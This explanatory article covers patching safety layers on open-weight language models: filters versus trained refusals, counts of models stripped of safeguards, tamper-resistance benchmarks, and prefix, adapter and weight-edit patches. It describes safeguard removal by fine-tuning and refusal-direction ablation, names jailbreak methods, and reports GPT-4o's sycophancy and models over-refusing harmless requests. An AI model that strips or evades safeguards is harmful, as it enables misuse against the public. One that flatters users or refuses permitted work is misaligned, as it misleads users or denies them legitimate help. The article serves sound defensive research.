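# Patchable safety layers for openly distributed model weights

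## What happens to a safeguard once model weights are downloaded

An AI language model is stored as a large file of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model over the internet, as with ChatGPT. Others publish *open weights*, which anyone may download, run and modify on their own machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open even if its training data and code stay private and its licence forbids certain uses.

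A model's *operator* is whoever runs a copy of it. For a hosted model, this is usually the developer. For open weights, the operator may be a hospital, a hobbyist or a fraudster, and the developer generally cannot tell which.

A *safety layer* is any part of a running system meant to prevent harmful use. A *patch* is a change to that layer that the developer issues after release for copies already in use, for example to fix a flaw. Browser and phone makers issue patches routinely. Developers who publish model weights have no such routine, and it is not clear that they could.

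Many users also change the models they download. They may train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, compress it to run on a laptop or edit its weights directly. Each result is a *derivative*, in which the developer's safeguard may be intact, damaged or missing.

### Inside the weights or beside them

The usual safeguard inside the weights is trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Other safeguards sit outside the weights. They may include a filter, which is a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs, a written policy for the filter to apply, or a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*,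 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the same distinction between "model-based" and "scaffolding-based" safeguards.

Refusal behavior is part of the weights file, so every download includes it. The developer's filters are included only if it ships a *deployment bundle*, which packages the weights with the code, filters and settings needed to run them. Often the operator has to build this outer layer alone. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that some businesses would need to add safeguards to match the protections in the company's hosted service.

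A safeguard's position also affects how easily it can be repaired. A developer can replace a filter without touching the weights, but changing trained refusals means changing the weights or adding to them. Unfortunately, filters are also easier to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider external filters well worth releasing with a model, but "trivial" for anyone who holds the model to disable. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that operators can switch filters off, but still considers them useful for guarding against accidents, stopping unsophisticated users, and giving other developers something to build into products.

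### A model OpenAI could withdraw and one it could not

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two releases by the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it raised safety concerns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

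OpenAI applied a fix outside the weights within hours and changed the weights themselves within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

The other release is gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. It is a file of about 61 gigabytes that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If someone finds a fault in it, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded. The comparison concerns what the developer could do about a fault, and does not assume that gpt-oss-120b has one as bad as GPT-4o's.

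In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that it could not then add mitigations or revoke access. It therefore had to do its safety work before release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and its safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber capability.

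The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both treat it as a fact that the open release of model weights is irreversible, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already pointed out that nothing stops users from keeping a flawed model. A host, by contrast, can update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The publisher of weights still has some influence. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows the spread of a harmful model and that a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. These measures affect future downloads and people who choose to switch.

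### Five questions to ask of a patch

In the GPT-4o case, one company made the fix, ran the model and could see the result. Open release splits those jobs between parties who may never be in contact, so anyone claiming that a released model "can be patched" has to answer five separate questions.

1. Can anyone make a fix? Some faults yield to a new filter or a small addition to the weights. Others lie in what the model knows.
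2. Does the fix reach the copy? The copy may sit on a machine with no internet connection, or in a derivative that somebody else published under another name.
3. Does the operator install it? Delivery puts a file within reach, and someone or something still has to load it.
4. Can an outsider check that it runs? An operator can report an update that never happened, or install it and switch it off an hour later.
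5. Can the operator remove it? If so, the patch protects only where the operator wants protection.

Building a good safety filter, delivering it, and finding out whether anyone uses it are separate problems. A developer may solve the first two and still not know whether a single copy of the model uses the new filter.

### Willing, negligent and hostile operators

What happens to a safeguard after the weights are downloaded depends heavily on who holds the copy. A willing operator installs patches, a negligent one does not, and a hostile one wants the safeguard removed.

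Suppose a developer publishes a model with a filter that blocks requests for help with poisons. Six months later, a researcher finds that the filter misses such requests in Portuguese, and the developer releases a better filter the same week. A university computing department that subscribes to the developer's notices installs it the day it comes out. A small travel agency that runs the same model behind its booking page keeps the old filter, because the contractor who set up the model has moved on and nobody reads the notices. A third operator, who wanted instructions for poisons, deleted the original filter the day he downloaded the model and won't install the new one.

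The patch was equally good in all three cases. It solved the university's problem, and it would have solved the travel agency's if the software had updated itself. Its quality made no difference for the third operator, and only weights that do not work without the safety layer could have constrained him.

"Hostile" here means opposed to the safeguard and does not imply a crime. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a National Public Radio story carried by WXXI News, the head of an AI security company names cybersecurity research as a legitimate use for models without guardrails, and a counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. The developer of one popular removal tool told the reporters that he objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. People like these would decline a patch on principle.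 An operator can also accept one patch and oppose the next if it makes the model refuse his ordinary work.

### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and attestation

Proposals for patching open models borrow four tools from computer security.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and anyone can compute it. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes instead of sending the file.

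A *digital signature* is a value that shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. The signer computes it with the secret key, usually from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Phone updates use both a hash and a signature. The manufacturer computes the hash of the new software and signs it. The phone, which has carried the manufacturer's public key since it left the factory, downloads the file, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If an attacker has altered the file on the way, the check fails and the phone does not install it. The signature establishes where the file came from and that nobody altered it, but not that the owner agreed to install it. A phone maker also builds the device that performs the check, whereas the operator of an open model controls the whole machine and can remove the checking code. For model patches,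 a signature therefore mainly protects operators who want the patch from installing a forged one.

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a processor mode meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering the program inside it. Normally, a computer's owner can inspect everything on it. How well this protection holds against someone with physical access to the machine is a separate question.

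*Remote attestation* lets an outsider check what an enclave is running. The hardware computes a hash, called the *measurement*, of the code and settings loaded into the enclave, and signs a statement containing it. The outsider compares this measurement with that of the approved safety code. A match identifies the code but doesn't show how well it prevents harm.

### How common removal is

Hostile operators are numerous enough to matter. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* covers tests that the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice ran in 2026 on models stripped of their safeguards. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded such models 13 million times. The newspaper offers no independent count. Its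 reporters used the tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The creator also claimed to have done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which is faster than any developer could plausibly find a flaw and ship a patch. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

Independent counts exist, but they measure different things:

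| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | "Uncensored" models among more than 700,000 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) | Original stripped models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed, repackaged copies, same period | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | Models stripped by one particular technique, May 2026 | over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |

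These counts are approximate. 10a Labs, for instance, sorted its candidates with a single AI classifier and no human check, and it counted repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once. Still, the counts are consistently in the range of roughly thousands to low tens of thousands, and the last row shows steep growth. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects built on such models. It classed a quarter of them as openly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

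Repackaged copies may be the bigger problem for patching. Each original has an average of 2.4 of them, mostly made by other people under other accounts. After data collection, one account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist. A developer who wanted to patch those copies would have no list of them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, is the most systematic test of how well built-in safeguards hold. It subjected each of 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification, some hostile and some innocent, then scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. To ensure the altered models were still useful, it kept only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score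 on a general knowledge and reasoning exam.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some started with higher scores than others, including one Mistral model that scored 0.64 before any modification. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so an operator who adapts a model to his own business can weaken its refusals without meaning to.

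The study's sample is narrower than the publicity suggests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* refers to 21 of the most popular models, but all of those listed are small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five are research variants of a single Llama model with extra defences. Trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone does not seem to help. The study covers only trained refusals.

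### Patchability is not tamper resistance

*TamperBench* measures *tamper resistance*, which is whether a safeguard stays in place when someone tries to remove it. *Patchability* is the developer's ability to change the safeguard later. People often discuss the two together, but a model can have either without the other.

A filter beside the weights is patchable but has almost no tamper resistance. Removing dangerous material from the data before training can resist tampering much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained this way, which contain little harmful knowledge for an attacker to recover. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in that research, reports that the approach resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of data filtering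 proved ineffective for gpt-oss. Even where filtering works, it is hard to patch, because the developer has to choose the forbidden topics before training. If a new danger is discovered a year after release, the knowledge is already in every copy, and Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model.

Attempts to harden the refusals themselves have gone less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method to do this, tested it against 26 simulated attackers in biosecurity alone, and called the problem tractable but reported that some attacks still succeeded. When Hossain and colleagues tested a model hardened in this way, its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended version. But its exam score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original, so it had also lost much of its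 usefulness. Casper and colleagues doubt that any method can do more than make removal difficult, since enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard.

A patch needs some tamper resistance to constrain a hostile operator. Tamper-resistant safeguards also need patches, because a safeguard that nobody can remove may still be flawed. The fault in GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, came from OpenAI's own training rather than from tampering, so a perfectly tamper-resistant copy on a user's machine would have kept it.

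## Choosing the part to replace and building the patch

A developer who learns of a flaw has to decide which part of the system to change. Suppose again that a filter misses Portuguese requests for poisons. If the filter follows a written policy that covers only English, the developer can add a sentence to the policy. If the filter handles Portuguese badly, the developer needs a better filter. If the model itself should refuse such requests, the developer has to change the model's behavior, either by feeding in extra numbers with the user's message or by changing the weights.

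### Six parts a developer can replace

A written policy is one or more pages of text. A *classifier* is the model a filter uses to sort text as allowed or forbidden. A *learned prefix* is a block of numbers that the software puts in front of every user message. An *adapter* is a small set of numbers that the software adds to some of the model's weights. A direct weight change edits a large share of the weights, and a new *checkpoint* replaces the entire weights file.

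Where possible, the table below uses Meta's Llama-2-7B, whose roughly 6.7 billion parameters take up about 13.5 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The runtime overhead figures for the prefix and the ordinary adapter come from *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM. The one-direction adapter comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

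| Part | Size of the patch | Cost while running | Tied to the exact base model? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A few kilobytes | The classifier rereads the policy at every check | No, but tied to the classifier | The wording is ambiguous, or the classifier cannot apply it |
| Classifier | Up to 16 GB for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | A second model in memory, run at every check | No | It misses unfamiliar kinds of request or blocks harmless ones |
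| Learned prefix | 0.4 MB of numbers | About 2.5% | Yes | It produces stock answers, and a later prefix can undo it |
| Adapter | About 80 MB for an ordinary one, about 0.5 MB for one that strengthens a single direction in a 1-billion-parameter model | About 24% if kept separate, none once added to the weights | The architecture must match; effects on derivatives vary | The model refuses more harmless requests, and some derivatives get worse |
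| Direct weight change | Up to the size of the model | None | Yes | Excessive refusal, lost ability |
| New checkpoint | 13.5 GB | None | It replaces the base, so derivatives need rebuilding | It can bring new faults, as GPT-4o's update did in April 2025 |

A policy and a classifier handle only text, so the same filter can work with Llama, Qwen or a derivative of either. The other parts act on a particular model's internal numbers, so the developer has to build them for that model and check them again on each derivative.

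Download size matters less for an operator with a server than for a phone or a factory device with a poor connection. Arif and colleagues put the download of a full 7-billion-parameter model at about 19 minutes on a 100-megabit connection, and that of a prefix at less than a second. A new checkpoint causes the most trouble for operators who have fine-tuned the old one, because they have to repeat that work or go without the fix.

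None of the six parts constrains a hostile operator. The choice of part affects how easily a willing operator can apply the fix, and may affect whether a negligent one applies it at all. It does not make the model less open, since everyone can still run, study and modify it.

### Changing a rule by changing a text file

Developers train most classifiers on examples of allowed and forbidden text, and have to retrain them when the rule changes. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes its rule as text each time it runs. OpenAI released it as a research preview on 29 October 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It comes in two sizes, both fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy them.

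The operator, or the developer on the operator's behalf, writes a policy that defines what to forbid. The software sends the classifier this policy as its system message, along with the text to judge. The classifier writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. In the software library that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a short extra instruction makes the reply end with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and the software acts on that word. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the non-profit ROOST, covers how to word a policy and how long to make it.

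A patch can then be an edited text file. In the Portuguese example, the developer might change "requests for instructions to make poisons" to "requests, in any language, for instructions to make poisons". The new rule applies from the next message onward, and the developer needs no training examples or graphics processors. But no wording will fix the filter if the classifier handles Portuguese too poorly to apply the rule, so the developer has to test the edited policy on the requests that got through.

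Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the models outperformed GPT-5 at launch on benchmarks involving several policies. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks. Maginative considered the models best suited to emerging risks, changing policies and cases where an explanation matters more than speed. An emergency patch fits that description quite well. A developer could issue a new policy the day a problem is reported, then replace it with a trained classifier after collecting enough examples.

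Running the classifier takes considerable memory and time. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card. The smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active, and fits on a processor with 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* card. An operator who runs Llama-2-7B in 13.5 GB may therefore have to double the available memory to add even the smaller classifier. Each check is delayed while the classifier reads the policy and writes its reasoning, and a filter that screens both the user's request and the model's answer adds this delay twice.

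According to both model cards, the classifiers also work correctly only with *harmony*, OpenAI's message format. If an operator installs the right policy in the wrong format, the filter may run but not work properly.

### A prefix made of fifty virtual tokens

Arif and colleagues patch the model's input because some operators cannot spare the memory for a classifier, and because some flaws show up in how the model writes rather than in particular forbidden topics.

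Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The patch consists of 50 more lists of this length, called *virtual tokens*, which need not match any real word. The software puts them before the embeddings of the user's message, and the model processes them like 50 tokens of instructions. Training adjusts only these lists and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

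The patch therefore has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.4 MB, roughly 1/33,000 of the size of the 13.5 GB model. Arif and colleagues report that the actual file is 4.71 MB, which is small enough to email but more than ten times the size of the parameters, and they do not say what takes up the rest.

Training the prefix requires the flawed model and a safer *reference model*. The developer needs only the reference model's output text and can collect it through an online service. The training has two stages.

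In the first stage, supervised training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix so that the flawed model assigns a higher probability to each token of those answers. The prefix starts out as the embeddings of a written instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." On the toxicity test, the model's answers were clean on 82% of prompts when the prefix started as an instruction, compared with 34% when it started as random numbers.

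The second stage is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair the preferred answer *w* comes from the reference model and the rejected answer *l* from the flawed one. For any answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_{\text{patched}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x).$$

This is positive if the prefix has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Training then reduces the loss

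$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(w) - \Delta(l)]\big),$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that Arif and colleagues put at 0.1. If the prefix changes neither answer's probability, the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the bracket rises to 20, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. So the prefix improves by favouring the safe answer more than the unsafe one, relative to the original model.

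Neither stage was enough on its own. After supervised training, the patched model wrote fluently, but it ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

The researchers also filtered the pairs. For toxicity, they used Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1. They kept a pair only if the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.3 and the preferred answer scored no higher than 0.5. The second condition removes pairs in which even the preferred answer is toxic. For harmful requests, they used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept only pairs in which it judged the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe.

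Training the toxicity prefix for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. Arif and colleagues compare this with about 96 processor-hours for fine-tuning the model to be safer. But those 96 hours went into making the reference model, which the prefix needs, so the prefix saves that time only if a developer already has a safe model or can borrow one. Borrowing seems to work. When Aya-23, a model from another family, supplied the safe answers for Llama-2-7B, the patched model gave a toxic answer to 8.3% of prompts, compared with 18.3% with a Llama-2 reference.

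This flexibility applies to the answers used in training, not to the finished patch. Arif and colleagues trained a new prefix for every model they tested, although they call their patches portable. A prefix made for one model's embeddings has no obvious meaning in another's, and a model with embeddings of a different length could not load it.

### What the prefix fixed and what it may have broken

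The table shows the main results. "Written instruction" is the simplest alternative, a sentence asking the model to give safe or unbiased answers. The toxicity rows count prompts that led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts, and the gender rows count sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "she". The last three rows count harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

| Flaw | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Prefix | Reference model |
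|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic answers | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic answers | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered wording | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered wording | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gendered wording | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
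| Harmful requests | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The toxicity patches clearly work better than a written instruction. They also helped on ATTAQ, a set of prompts not used in training, where the rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. The exact figures are less reliable, because Arif and colleagues report 18.3% and 43% elsewhere for toxicity prefixes on the same model. The 18.3% comes from a test with only five attempts per prompt, and fewer attempts should give a rate lower than 12.5%.

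The gender results are weaker than they look. The patched models almost stopped using gendered words, but a second measure, the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to female and male words before it picks one, barely moved in Vicuna-13B. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1, it fell from 0.45 to 0.43. The patched Vicuna-7B also gave nearly identical descriptions of a sociable, outgoing person when asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The answers contain no gendered pronouns, but they ignore the colour and the hobby.

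The results on harmful requests look best but leave the most questions unanswered. The researchers first made the models more compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions, then gave them 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The patched models gave no unsafe answers. They also withstood three kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts written to get around refusals) on a sample of 100 harmful tasks where the unpatched models failed every time. But the researchers did not test whether these models still answered harmless requests, and a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also score 0%.

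There are other reasons to be cautious about that zero. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both. For each of the three base models, the patched and reference models also have the same reported *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, to four decimal places. This is strange for answers sampled with some randomness.

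Toxicity patching barely reduced general ability on two of the three models the researchers tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B went from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 65.9%, but Aya-23-8B dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%. In a separate breakdown by subject, Aya's computer security score fell from 66% to 52%. The developer can adjust the strength of the patch by changing β. In one trial on Llama-2-7B, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, but increased perplexity from about 10.8 to 13.2.

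The researchers trained an adapter by the usual method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which stores a change to a large matrix as the product of two much thinner ones. The adapter had 40 million parameters and cut toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. An operator can avoid the slowdown by adding the adapter to the weights before running the model. The prefix still has an advantage for a developer sending patches to phones because it is smaller.

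### One patch for many derivatives

Training a prefix for every derivative of a popular model would take far too long, and the developer does not know where most of them are. Han and Takahashi's *Safety Direction Adapter* (SDA) is meant to be a single patch for the whole family. The developer builds it once from the original model, and anyone with a derivative can load it.

The method relies on earlier findings that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal state, which is the list of numbers it computes at each layer from the text so far. To find this direction, Han and Takahashi give the original model a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones and record the internal state just before the answer begins. They average the states for each set, subtract the benign average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1 to get the direction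 *v*.

They then change the weight matrices that write to the internal state. For each such matrix *W*, they add

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

The part in brackets measures how much of the matrix's output lies along *v*. Multiplying by *v* turns that amount back into a full set of weights, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, the original matrix's output along *v* grows by 20% and the rest stays the same. The main version of SDA finds a separate *v* for each layer. Finding the directions uses about 6,000 prompts and takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, with no training.

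The patch file is small because each ΔW can be stored as one column and one row of numbers. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and an internal state of 2,048 numbers, the patch has about 229,000 parameters and takes up just under 0.5 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

The test used real derivatives from Hugging Face, including models fine-tuned for coding, calling software tools and cybersecurity, and some whose makers had deliberately weakened their refusals. Han and Takahashi scored each model on 15 public benchmarks, grouped into four measures from 0 to 100, where higher is better on all four. Each cell in the table gives the derivatives' average before and after the patch, with the original instruction-following model's score in brackets.

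| Original model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 (55.8) | 56.1 → 59.1 (61.0) | 30.0 → 27.9 (27.4) | 7.3 → 7.3 (16.9) | 36.1 → 38.4 (40.2) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 (64.0) | 60.1 → 69.0 (62.3) | 26.3 → 24.4 (46.4) | 22.0 → 22.6 (31.2) | 43.3 → 46.1 (51.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 (64.6) | 66.6 → 70.5 (74.9) | 31.3 → 26.9 (35.1) | 23.1 → 24.7 (36.5) | 46.7 → 47.3 (52.8) |
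| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 (55.0) | 66.6 → 69.6 (66.5) | 41.1 → 33.5 (44.6) | 43.0 → 40.5 (51.4) | 50.8 → 50.5 (54.4) |

The patch made derivatives in all four families more resistant to harmful requests and cyber misuse, sometimes more so than the original model. It also made derivatives in every family refuse more harmless requests. At 27 billion parameters, the extra refusals and a small loss of general ability cancelled out the gains. The averages come from eight derivatives of the smallest Llama model and four in each of the other families, so one unusual model can noticeably change an average.

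Individual derivatives also responded differently. The mean scores of three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points after the patch. Vikhr-Instruct, one of the three, lost 1.8 points, mostly because it refused more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi traced part of the problem to the benign prompts they had used to find *v*. When they replaced these with general-purpose instructions from the Alpaca dataset, Vikhr-Instruct gained 0.5 points instead. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data, the same replacement raised the overall gain from 0.2 to 2.8 points but reduced the gain in resisting harmful requests from 4.6 to 1.6.

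The only reliable way to find out whether the patch suits a derivative is to test it on that derivative. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction with the original model's and found anything from a near-perfect match to almost no relation, but how close the match was did not predict how much the patch helped. One model with a very different direction gained 6.5 points, while another with almost the same direction gained 0.1.

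On the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, SDA raised the mean by 2.3 points. *SafetyLock*, an earlier method that adjusts the internal state while the model runs, lowered it by 2.4 points because the models rejected many more harmless requests. *RESTA*, which adds a full-sized correction to the weights, matched SDA's mean gain. It improved resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for SDA, but slightly raised acceptance of harmless ones. SDA's main advantages over RESTA are therefore that its file is smaller and it is easier to remove.

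Small differences in the results are weak evidence because the scoring was unreliable. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Using a single judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. Some labels were plainly wrong, including a refusal that the judges counted as acceptance. Han and Takahashi had no human-labelled sample to check the labels against, and they describe their figures as directional.

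They also did not test the attacks that a determined user would try, such as GCG, which searches for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusals; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds; and AutoDAN, which generates natural-looking jailbreaks automatically. They did not test attackers with access to the weights either. The results apply to users who send fixed prompts to a model whose operator chose to install the patch. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find *v*, though the individual prompts were different.

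Changing a plus sign to a minus turns SDA into a tool for removing refusals, because the edit then weakens the direction instead of strengthening it. Earlier researchers used this kind of edit to make models comply with harmful requests. Han and Takahashi therefore want to review the risk of misuse before they release their adapters. That would make their work somewhat less open and probably prevent little misuse, because the original weights are public and, by their own account, anyone with one graphics processor can find the direction in a minute or two.

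### When a safer model refuses too much

Developers had run into excessive refusal well before SDA. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a program. A model may refuse because the request contains the word "kill".

They measured the problem on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before any patch, jailbreaks succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built around such misleading wording. Two existing methods, SafeDecoding and ROSE, reduced jailbreak success to 2% and 1% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 80.8% and 43.2%. Both would score well on a test of jailbreaks alone, but the added refusals would make the model much less useful to a pharmacist or a programmer and give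 an operator good reason to remove the patch.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, SafePatching, makes two weight changes from the same harmful examples. For the first, they train the model away from giving the harmful answers. For the second, they train a separate copy towards giving them, which weakens its refusals. In each case the patch is the difference between the trained weights and the original ones. They keep only some of the entries in each patch, choosing them to reduce conflicts between the two, and add both to the original model:

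$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha P_{\text{safety}} + \beta P_{\text{over-refusal}}}{p}.$$

Here θ is the original weights, *p* is the share of entries kept, and α and β (unrelated to the β in preference training) set the strength of each patch. The combined patch cut jailbreak success to 7.25% and refusals on XSTest to 3.33%, while scores on general ability stayed about the same. Without the first patch, the second cut refusals of harmless prompts to zero but let jailbreaks succeed more than 80% of the time.

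Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. A patch needs testing on the model that will use it, because its effects can differ between models. In their tests, a variant of RESTA raised refusals on XSTest from 8% to about 66% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Han and Takahashi found RESTA slightly helpful on this measure with their Llama-3.2-1B derivatives.

### Tests to run before issuing a patch

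These results suggest five tests for any patch: whether it fixes the reported flaw, whether earlier fixes still work, whether the model still answers harmless requests, whether the model keeps its general ability, and whether the patch works with others an operator may have installed. No study ran all five tests on the same patch.

| Test | Arif and colleagues | Han and Takahashi | Zhao and colleagues |
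|---|---|---|---|
| Reported flaw | Yes, for toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests | Yes, on ten benchmarks of harmful and cyber requests | Yes, with four kinds of jailbreak |
| Earlier flaws | Yes, on Llama-2-7B | No | Yes, over three successive patches |
| Harmless requests | No | Yes, on three benchmarks | Yes, on two, with a human judge |
| General ability | Only for the toxicity patches | Yes, on two benchmarks | Yes, on several |
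| Combination with other patches | Yes, by stacking, averaging and retraining | No | Two opposing patches merged into one |

When testing the reported flaw, a developer should try new wordings as well as the original examples, and report how many it tried. Arif and colleagues' test found no failures in 320 harmful requests, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level, even if the test requests are typical of real ones. At that rate, a model that receives a million such requests would give about 10,000 harmful answers.

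The test for earlier flaws matters because a new patch can undo an old one. In one of Arif and colleagues' experiments, a toxicity prefix alone reduced Llama-2-7B's rate of toxic answers from 100% to 43%. They then added a fix for gender bias in several ways. Placing a second prefix next to the first raised the toxicity rate to 83%, and averaging the numbers in two separately trained prefixes raised it to 100%. The best result was 58%, which came from training a single prefix on toxicity and then on gender bias with toxicity examples mixed in.

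Adding a third fix, for harmful requests, raised toxicity to 85% with a single retrained prefix and 93% with stacked ones. These versions answered harmful requests safely 94% and 100% of the time, so a developer who tested only the newest fix would have missed the problem. Averaging all three prefixes failed on all three risks, and the model answered only 8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 10% before any patch. Arif and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that joining prefixes end to end combines them into a patch for several risks.

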